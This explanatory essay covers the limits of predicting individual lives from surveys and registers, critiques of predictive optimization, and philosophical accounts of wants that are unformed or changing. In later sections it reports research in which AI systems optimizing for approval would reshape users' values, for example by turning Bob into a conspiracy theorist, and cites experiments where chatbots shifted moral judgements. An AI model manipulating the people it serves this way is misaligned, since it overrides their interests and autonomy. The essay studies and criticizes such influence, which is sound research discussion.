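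Charles went to an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him. During the term the survey covered, he worked in the basement and often played video games. The model had predicted an average grade of 3.15 out of 4, but he got 1.75. His grades recovered after his mother banned him from the basement.

In other cases the relevant facts already existed, but the survey had not recorded them, or had recorded them too crudely. Lola, who did better than predicted, had an elderly neighbour who got her ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. Hennessey had said at nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the most negative answer available, but the two fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. Hennessey's average grade was 1.25, against a prediction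 of 2.71.

These stories are plausible, but the families told them afterwards, and other children lose a parent without failing at school. The interviews therefore show what could make a forecast fail, but not how much each cause contributed to the error.

Collecting more information about each family, such as details about neighbours and basements, would not necessarily improve predictions. More variables reduce the error that even the best possible model would make, but they also make learning harder. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible kinds of family, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. A model limited to 1,000 variables and the interactions between pairs of them would still have 500,500 numbers to estimate, and the teams had only 2,121 families to learn from. Data on more families would reduce the learning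 error, but would not help a model predict events such as a father's unexpected death.

### Deaths in Denmark and births in the Netherlands

*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) argues that accurate predictions about individuals are possible using government registers, which cover far more people than any survey. The researchers used Danish records of health, work, income and residence from 2008 to 2015. They turned each record into a short sentence in an artificial language, such as one describing a month's pay for a guard at a castle in Elsinore. They then trained a transformer, life2vec, to fill in missing parts of each person's sequence of events and to recognise when events were in the wrong order.

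The main test was to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the four years from January 2016. The researchers scored the model with a correlation between predictions and outcomes, adjusted for people whose fate was unknown, such as emigrants. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Life2vec scored 0.41, 11% better than the other models, which included insurers' life tables and older kinds of neural network. It still made many mistakes about individuals. The school model would score 0.5 on the unadjusted version, although scores from such different populations are only roughly comparable.

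The researchers also predicted how people would answer four questions about their personality, such as whether they often speak on behalf of a group. Life2vec did better than guessing, but was significantly better than an older kind of network on only two of the four.

Life2vec's lead over other models does not show whether personal history or social position mattered more, because the records contain both. Diagnoses are part of a person's history, while income and address also show their social position. Life2vec predicted deaths better for people with more health events on record, which suggests that medical history helped. But predicting who will die of an illness is quite different from predicting what people will decide to do.

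Having a child is more often a decision. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 competition in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 had a child between 2021 and 2023, using information from 2020 or earlier. Some worked with a survey of 1,382 people whose outcomes were known. A smaller group also used registers covering all of the roughly six million residents in that age range.

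The organisers scored predictions with F1, which combines two shares: how many of the people a model picks go on to have a child, and how many of the people who have a child it picks. In the school example both shares are 12 out of 20, so F1 is 0.6. The results were:

| Data | Model | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | Age, sex, existing children, partner and education only | 0.19 |
| Registers | Life2vec, adapted to the task | 0.57 |
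| Registers | Language model, adapted to the task | 0.57 |
| Registers | Best model, based on decision trees | 0.59 |
| Survey | Age, sex, existing children, partner and education only | 0.25 |
| Survey | Stated intention to have a child, and when | 0.64 |
| Survey | Best model, also based on decision trees | 0.76 |

The best register model found 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it picked had one. Its F1 score is three times that of the model with only basic facts, but this comparison somewhat overstates the register model's advantage. The basic model picked only people whose predicted chance of having a child was above 50%, and few people have a chance that high when 15% of the population has a child. Several teams had adjusted this threshold to get the highest F1.

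Simply asking people about their intentions worked strikingly well. A model that used only people's answers about whether and when they intended to have a child beat 62% of the survey submissions. When the researchers removed the answers about intentions from two of the better models, accuracy dropped substantially, and the rest of the survey data did not make up for the loss.

The best survey model's lead over the register model is partly an artefact, because a larger share of the people in the survey had children (22%), which raises F1. After the researchers corrected for this difference, the survey model's F1 was 0.63. That model still made smaller errors than the register model on the same people, although the register model was trained on data from about four million others.

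In a further test, adding the register model's forecasts to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68, so the registers contained some predictive information that was missing from people's answers. Data on more people would add little, since the register model hardly improved after the first 100,000.

### Dropout scores in Wisconsin

Between 2012 and 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gave schools a forecast like the one in the school example. It used more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades six to nine to estimate the risk that they would not graduate. According to *Identifying At-Risk K-12 Students in Multimodal Online Environments* (2020), the system selected some of the best models from many candidates and averaged them.

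Whether such scores are useful depends partly on how much they add to knowing which school a pupil attends. Suppose that 40 of the 100 pupils at one school will drop out, and 4 of the 100 at another. Scores for individuals divide them further:

| School | Pupils | Individual risk | Expected dropouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| First | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| Second | 20 | 12% | 2.4 |
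| Second | 80 | 2% | 1.6 |

If the state can pay for 100 tutoring places, choosing the 100 pupils with the highest scores is the same as choosing everyone at the first school, so the scores add nothing even though they are accurate. If it can pay for only 50 places, tutoring the 50 highest-scoring pupils would reach 30 future dropouts, while a lottery at the first school would reach about 20. Individual scores are therefore most useful when help is scarce and pupils at the same school differ a lot. Where schools are very unequal, the state may do as well by helping whole schools, without labelling any child.

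Teachers also can't tell from a high score what to do. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that Wisconsin gave schools no guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically collect data on what the schools did. Even if graduation rates had risen, nobody could have learned from the state's records which kind of help had worked.

### The case against predictive optimization

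In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues make a general case against predictive optimization, their term for systems that use machine learning to predict something about an individual's future and then base a decision about that individual on the prediction. COMPAS, which courts use to predict reoffending, is an example. The term excludes a program that decides which districts to patrol, because it makes no decisions about individuals, and one that learns from human graders how to grade essays, because it makes no prediction about the future.

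Wang and colleagues invent a state, West Dakota, that abolishes its minimum driving age and instead gives licences to people who are unlikely to crash according to a model. This might at first prevent accidents and let more teenagers drive. But people from rich neighbourhoods get better scores, so families move there to improve their children's chances. Teenagers who pass start to think of themselves as safe drivers and take more risks, while those who fail cannot find out why. Most people would reject this scheme, and Wang and colleagues argue that people accept similar ones in courts and hiring only because they are used to them.

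They make seven objections:

| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A pupil is likely to leave because she is moving to another city, so tutoring won't keep her |
| Developers can't measure what they care about | Courts want to prevent crimes but have records of arrests |
| The training data come from different people | In some places that use one pre-trial risk tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
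| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A model with two facts about a defendant is about as accurate as COMPAS, which has 137 |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | COMPAS wrongly rates more Black defendants as high risk |
| Proper appeals use up the promised savings | A rejected driver needs an explanation and somebody to hear the case |
| People change their behaviour to suit the model | Families move house to get a teenager a licence |

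Wang and colleagues searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible systems of this kind and examined eight closely. They found at least partial evidence for every objection in every case. They chose these eight because the systems' decisions were important and far-reaching, so the results may not hold for minor systems. They conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate until the developers show otherwise.

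Defenders can reply that the alternatives are also flawed. Fixed rules are often crude, for instance when a family just above an income limit gets nothing, and officials seldom test whether the rules achieve their purpose. Human judges are inconsistent, and a model can improve on a less accurate judge without being very accurate itself. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing judges' bail decisions with a model could reduce the number of people in jail before trial by 40% without increasing crime.

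Wang and colleagues answer that rules need not be so crude, because on many tasks a formula simple enough to work out by hand is about as accurate as machine learning. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues claim that many policy decisions are like deciding whether to carry an umbrella and need only a forecast. Wang and colleagues say they have found no real case in which the best action could be chosen without knowing its effects.

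The bail estimate is a good answer to the objection about accuracy, but not to the one about appeals, since a defendant may be unable to challenge a model even if it is right more often than a judge. How forecasts are used also matters. Tutoring the 20 pupils at 60% would reach 12 future dropouts, compared with about four if the head chose 20 by lottery. The other eight would get some tutoring they didn't need. If she expelled the 20 instead, she would remove eight pupils who would have stayed.

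### Missing data, chance and the ability to choose otherwise

People disagree about why these forecasts fail. Sara McLanahan, who helped lead both the long-running family study and the Challenge, said that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020). Critics such as Véliz suggest that people can defy a forecast because they are free to choose.

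Researchers can test whether data are missing by adding more. The Dutch forecasts improved when the researchers combined registers with survey answers, which shows that each source had lacked something. Chance is harder to measure, but Sivak and colleagues estimated part of it by simulating a population in which everyone either intended to have a child or did not, and never changed their mind. Luck still affected how soon couples who wanted a child conceived, and some pregnancies and contraceptives failed. Even a model given everyone's intentions could not predict the births perfectly. With the survey's mix of people, its F1 score was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births resulted from failed contraception.

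The best real model scored 0.76, so chance of this kind explains only part of the shortfall. The rest could come from missing data, other kinds of luck (such as losing a job or meeting a partner), or people changing their minds. The scores don't distinguish between these causes. Of the 337 women in the Dutch survey who had partners and had said they did not expect another child, 12 had one within three years. Some may have changed their minds and others may have become pregnant by accident, but the model's error is the same in either case.

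Low accuracy therefore can't show that people are able to choose otherwise. The weather is hard to predict a month ahead, even though no choice is involved. Bella's grades fell after a death she had no control over. Charles did choose to play games in the basement, but a forecaster who knew where he was working that term might have predicted that choice.

High accuracy would not show that people lack this ability either. The Dutch respondents who carried out their plans to have a child were predictable because of a choice they had made, as is the colleague who always arrives when she says she will.

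Even a complete record of a person's past might not settle whether they choose freely. If forecasts still failed, the cause could be free choice, but it could also be chance, which gives a person no control over what happens. If the forecasts succeeded, many philosophers would say that the person could still have chosen otherwise, meaning that they would have acted differently if they had seen a good enough reason to. Evidence for that kind of freedom comes from giving people reasons and seeing how they respond, as when the head tells a pupil about her 60% risk and she decides to take the tutoring.

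## Wants that a person has not yet formed

The pupil may not have wanted tutoring until the head told her about her 60% risk. If she formed the want during that conversation, rather than hiding it or failing to act on it before then, a model fitted to her earlier behaviour had no such want to capture.

People haven't yet formed some of their future wants when their data is collected. The shopper who picks up margarine is a different case, because he already wants butter and a better record might show it. If nothing about people at the time of collection settles which wants they will form, then no record could reveal those wants, however complete, and neither could any assumption about people's mistakes. A model might still forecast that a child who hates coffee will want it at thirty, but serving the child coffee now wouldn't help, because the child doesn't want it now.

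### Choices that change what people value

The philosopher L. A. Paul's main example of a transformative experience is having a first child. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), Paul compares a prospective parent to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary knows all the science of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Until she sees red, she can't know what it is like, or whether it will delight or terrify her, so she can't put a value on seeing it. Paul calls such experiences epistemically transformative. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is another example, but having a child is often also personally transformative, because it can replace a person's core preferences.

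Under decision theory, people should multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. Paul argues that someone who chooses parenthood for what it will be like has no value to multiply. More cautious rules, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, don't help because they also require values.

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reply that people can often estimate the value of an experience they can't imagine. If everyone who looked into a mystery box enjoyed it, it would be reasonable to look, even if nobody could describe what they saw. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul answers that people who rely on such reports are not basing their choice on what the experience will be like for them.

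Paul's answer matters to someone who wants to choose authentically. It matters less for prediction, because a model can compare a prospective parent with similar people who already have children, without having to imagine parenthood. The philosopher Sarah Moss points out a problem with such comparisons. Suppose half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A forecast of 50% is then badly wrong for anyone who will decline one, and people often can't tell whether they belong to an exceptional group like this.

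Even a good forecast of future wants leaves open how much they should count now. Richard Pettigrew proposes combining the values of a person's past, present and future selves, each with a weight. In a simplified version, suppose someone now values a childless life at 6 and parenthood at 4. Data on similar people suggest that after having a child they would have an 80% chance of valuing parenthood at 9 and a 20% chance of valuing it at 2, which averages 7.6. If they stay childless, they will go on valuing that life at 6. With a weight w on the present self, parenthood is worth

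4w + 7.6(1 − w) = 7.6 − 3.6w

This is more than 6 only if w is below about 0.44. The data can supply the 7.6 but not w. Paul also objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves like other people, and that their values may be impossible to measure on one scale.

### Learning to want something

Agnes Callard thinks people seldom change as abruptly as Paul's example suggests. As Thomason explains in *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book of the same name, people who become parents have usually spent time with children and tried to imagine family life, in a process that stops and starts. Callard uses "aspiration" to mean working towards a value that one doesn't yet hold. Someone learning to appreciate wine, for example, begins with only a vague idea of what there is to appreciate. Callard calls such a person's reasons "proleptic", meaning that the reasons are provisional and point to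 a value the person hopes to understand better later.

Aspiration is a problem for any service that learns from what people enjoy. Suppose a listener is determined to learn to love symphonies but falls asleep during most of them. A service that counted the unfinished symphonies would stop recommending them. The listener doesn't love symphonies yet but wants to, and this shows in actions such as enrolling in a course or replaying a piece that was dull the first time. A model could learn to recognise these actions, though they would not show whether the listener will succeed.

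*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another review of Callard's book, objects that Callard's aspirants have no desire for their pursuits, only intellectual respect for them. Most people who take up music probably already enjoy something about it. If so, their later wants grow partly out of present ones, and the sceptic has fewer examples of wants with no basis in the present.

Ruth Chang thinks that when a person's reasons don't settle which of two options to take, the person can commit to one and thereby give themselves a new reason for it. If that is right, the reason doesn't exist until the person chooses, so a model can't find it in any earlier record. Many philosophers doubt that people can create reasons by an act of will.

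### Wants that people construct when asked

Psychologists have found that people often work out a preference only when somebody asks for it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) summarises the evidence. People look more favourably on a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the figures are equivalent. Their preferences can also vary with whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. After choosing, people tend to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking about a preference helps to form it.

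Unformed wants complicate the advice to add questions to behavioural data. Popowski and colleagues used a language model to interview people about their ideal social media feed. The interviews may have uncovered what people already wanted or helped them decide. Either would explain why more of them preferred the resulting feed.

Kanwal and Tran report that choosing changes preferences mainly when they are weak or uncertain to begin with, and that values such as security and achievement are relatively persistent. The evidence therefore doesn't show that people make up every preference on the spot. A designer can test whether a preference is stable by asking about it in several ways. If a viewer says they want to be asleep by eleven whether the question mentions tired mornings or missed videos, the wording did not produce the answer.

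### What people would want if they knew more

Some wants that people haven't formed may still follow from facts about them now. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton described a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. On Railton's account, what is good for Lonnie is what a fully informed and rational version of him would want him to want in his actual situation. That version would want him to want clear fluids. Lonnie has never wanted them, but the state of his body and his wish to feel better are already reasons for him to drink them.

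In 1971, Harry Frankfurt drew attention to wants about one's own wants. An unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants this desire not to move them to act. Similarly, the late-night viewer may want the next video but wish they didn't. A helper who strengthened that viewer's desire for sleep would give them a want they already want to have. Gary Watson objected that a want about a want is only another want, and asked why it should have more authority than the rest. The viewer's wish to be someone who goes to bed early might come from a parent's scolding that they would reject if they thought about it.

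*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes that a hypothetical, extremely powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were", to the extent that their wishes would then agree. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knew this would not help Fred by giving him box A.

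Three quantities limit how far Yudkowsky trusts such a prediction. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is, "muddle" is how much the person's wishes contradict one another, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The distance is short for box B, because Fred would agree at once. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his decision if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as something Fred really wants, but he calls the distance to that conclusion medium.

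Yudkowsky is much more cautious about what people should do for one another. He thinks people should not go beyond what a friend would readily agree to, because they predict badly and are too inclined to interfere.

### When different routes of reflection end in different places

In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel challenged the idea of a fully informed self. To compare all the lives open to someone, this self would have to know what living each one is like. But for an Amish person who has never heard of other ways of life, that ignorance is part of the experience, and a self who knows every alternative can't share it. If the self tries the lives one after another, the earlier ones will affect how it experiences the later ones. People who reflect in different ways may therefore reach different conclusions, each well informed.

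A cooking game that Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* shows how this could happen. A player divides their time between putting onions in pots and serving soup, and doing either task makes them like it more. Let θ, between 0 and 1, be how much they care about onions, with 1 − θ left for serving. Delivering an onion changes θ to (1 + θ)/2, and serving soup changes it to θ/2. A player who starts at 0.5 and tries both tasks once ends up with

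onions first: 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.375

soup first: 0.5 → 0.25 → 0.625

Both players have had the same two experiences, but one now prefers serving soup and the other prefers onions. So the question of what a player would want after trying everything has no single answer.

One reply to Sobel is that the ideal self could forget each life before starting the next and remember them all at the end. Sobel considered this and rejected it, and it is hard to see why an ordinary person should be bound by the preferences of such a strange mind. A more modest reply is that good advice rarely requires so much knowledge. Lonnie needs to learn only one fact about milk, and he will then choose clear fluids however he sensibly reflects on it.

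Yudkowsky replies that the AI should act only where the routes converge. Where they don't, it should leave people's options open and wait for them to decide. It should also need much less certainty to prevent something people would regret than to push them towards something they can't yet understand. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values won't converge among the proposal's main problems, and reports that Yudkowsky considered it obsolete almost as soon as it appeared. Convergence still works well for deciding whether a helper may act on an unformed want in the cases of box B and clear fluids, but it doesn't settle the cook's case.

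### When a system changes the wants it serves

A helper's actions can also determine which wants a person forms. Such help changes the standard people use to judge it, just as a performative prediction changes the outcome it forecasts.

Carroll and colleagues model how a person's wants can change by giving the person a cognitive state, θ, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. A reward function R_θ(s, a) gives the value that a person in state θ places on the system taking action a in situation s. The system's action can change both the situation and θ. The person may judge the same action differently in different states, and the model doesn't specify which judgement counts.

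In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state:

| | Show conspiracy theories | Leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| Value to natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Value to influenced Bob | 100 | −100 |

Suppose designers add up Bob's verdicts as he gives them, one a day for H days. A system that always shows the theories loses 100 on the first day and gains 100 on each later day, while one that leaves him alone gains 10 a day:

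always show: −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

leave alone: 10H

Over two days, the system totals 20 if it leaves Bob alone and 0 if it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so leaving him alone is better. Over three days, the totals are 30 and 100, so the system does best to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, although he would have hated the idea at the start. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained for long-term engagement have roughly this objective.

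They compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each. For a natural Bob and a period of at least three days, the results are:

| Whose verdict counts | What the system does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Shows the theories | Later approval can outweigh an unwelcome change |
| Bob's at the end | Shows the theories | Ignores what he wanted before |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | Would keep an influenced Bob influenced |
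| Bob's as he would have developed without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him develop better than that |
| Bob's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Leaves him alone | Often allows the system to do nothing useful |
| Bob's today, with no planning ahead | Leaves him alone | In other cases, favours clickbait that costs him later |
| That of whichever Bob the designers think is right | Depends on their choice | Somebody has to choose |
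| Every Bob's, each of whom must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Leaves him alone | Often allows the system to do nothing useful |

A system can also harm a person by sticking to their original wants. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will dislike it if he becomes one. A system that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

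Carroll and colleagues then give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She rates a nudge at −100 when tired and at 100 once energised. Many people who would protect Bob would approve of nudging Diana. But a rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. Someone could object that the numbers leave out relevant facts, such as whether the system is misleading Bob. Carroll and colleagues accept this but doubt that designers could include every such fact.

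Recent experiments suggest that influence on people's values is a practical concern. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations shifted people's moral judgements in a chosen direction and that the shift lasted at least 14 days. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that using language models temporarily moved people's priorities towards personal concerns. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that current training on human ratings considers only immediate preferences, and recommends collecting data on how users' preferences change over longer periods.

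Kanwal and Tran think the rule that every possible Bob must approve is too cautious, because doing nothing always satisfies it. They accept that AI systems will influence people and want to limit how. Their limits include one on the total conflict over time between a person's urges, goals, identity and values, and one on how much the person, looking back at the end, would wish things had gone differently.

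These two limits would not have stopped a system from making the viewer stop caring about sleep, which would have removed both the conflict and the regret. Kanwal and Tran also call for limits on manipulation and for keeping people's beliefs accurate, and preventing such a change would depend mostly on those measures. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) lists how to tell genuine moral assistance from subtle manipulation as an open research question. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, counts a change of values as genuine learning if the user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents them. This test is sensible, but a skilful manipulator would also try to make users feel that their new values represent them.

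### Two services for the late-night viewer

Suppose a company can offer the late-night viewer either of two services. The contentment service talks to them each evening until they no longer mind sleeping six hours. The bedtime service locks the app at eleven and reminds them why they wanted to stop. Both may change what the viewer wants, since someone who keeps to eleven for a year may come to love early mornings. Suppose the viewer would rate the services as follows, with 0 for having neither:

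| Who is judging | Contentment service | Bedtime service |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer now, at nine in the evening | −4 | 3 |
| The viewer after a year of the contentment service | 6 | −1 |
| The viewer after a year of the bedtime service | −5 | 5 |

If the company goes by the viewer's verdict at the end, it will choose the contentment service, which gets a 6 from the viewer it produces, against 5 for the bedtime service. If it goes by their verdict now, it will choose the bedtime service. If every possible viewer must approve, it can offer neither, because the contented viewer would find the lock a slight nuisance. This result is odd, since the contented viewer will exist only if the company provides the contentment service. A company that couldn't provide it could offer the bedtime service with everyone's approval.

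Facts about the viewer's past can be more useful than these ratings for choosing between the services. At nine o'clock the viewer decided to stop at a quarter to eleven. They have told friends that they want to sleep earlier and wish the next video didn't tempt them. They also care about being patient with their children, but let's suppose they snap at them after only six hours' sleep. The contentment service would stop the viewer minding about sleep but wouldn't make them more patient with their children. So the viewer's intention, their wants about their own wants, and what they would want if fully informed all favour the bedtime service.

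Another viewer with an identical log could need the contentment service instead. This viewer wakes rested after six hours but worries because they once read that everybody needs eight. The service could relieve this mistaken worry, and the viewer would probably thank anyone who explained the mistake to them today.

There may not yet be a fact about what a third viewer wants. A student with no job or children might come to love either early mornings or late nights, depending on which they tried first, like the player in the cooking game. Yudkowsky's advice to leave options open suits this student best.

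Even for the first viewer, we can decide the matter from the facts only if we assume that an intention or an informed want should count for more than later contentment. Someone who thinks only contentment matters could accept every fact and still choose the contentment service. But they would then have little reason to object to turning Bob into a happy conspiracy theorist.

### Whether letting the viewer decide settles it

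The company could explain both services and let the viewer choose. This has a clear advantage over using a forecast to choose for them. As Moran argued, a forecast of what someone will do can't replace their decision about what to do. Letting people choose also suits the student, whose decision may create a preference that no earlier fact about them supplied.

But somebody still has to decide when and how to ask. The viewer may choose the lock at nine and contentment at half past eleven. They might also answer differently if the same service were described as "stop feeling guilty about six hours of sleep" rather than "stop caring that you are tired". They can't be sure what it would be like not to care about sleep. And a company that earns more when people stay up has a reason to ask at half past eleven.

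Asking afterwards is worse. Suppose 95% of viewers approve of the contentment service after a year if it was good for them, and 95% also approve if it was bad for them, because approval is what the service produces. Hearing that a viewer approves then multiplies the odds that it was good for them by

0.95 / 0.95 = 1

so their approval is no evidence at all. The same objection applies to Nora's satisfaction with warehouse work, if she stopped wanting accountancy only because it was out of reach.

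The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested that people approach life-changing decisions in small, reversible steps, as couples do when they live together before marrying. The viewer could try each service for two weeks and then spend a week with neither before choosing. The pause would help if the services' effects wore off, because the viewer could then compare the two without being influenced by either. It would help less if the effects were still present a fortnight later, as they were in the chatbot experiment on moral judgements. The company should therefore start with the bedtime service, which the viewer can undo by removing a lock.

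If the viewer hears a fair account of both services at nine in the evening and chooses contentment, their friends may think the choice is a mistake but should probably respect it. The choice gives the company permission to begin, but it doesn't show that six hours will be enough, so someone other than the contented viewer, perhaps a doctor or the children, should have a say in whether the service is working.
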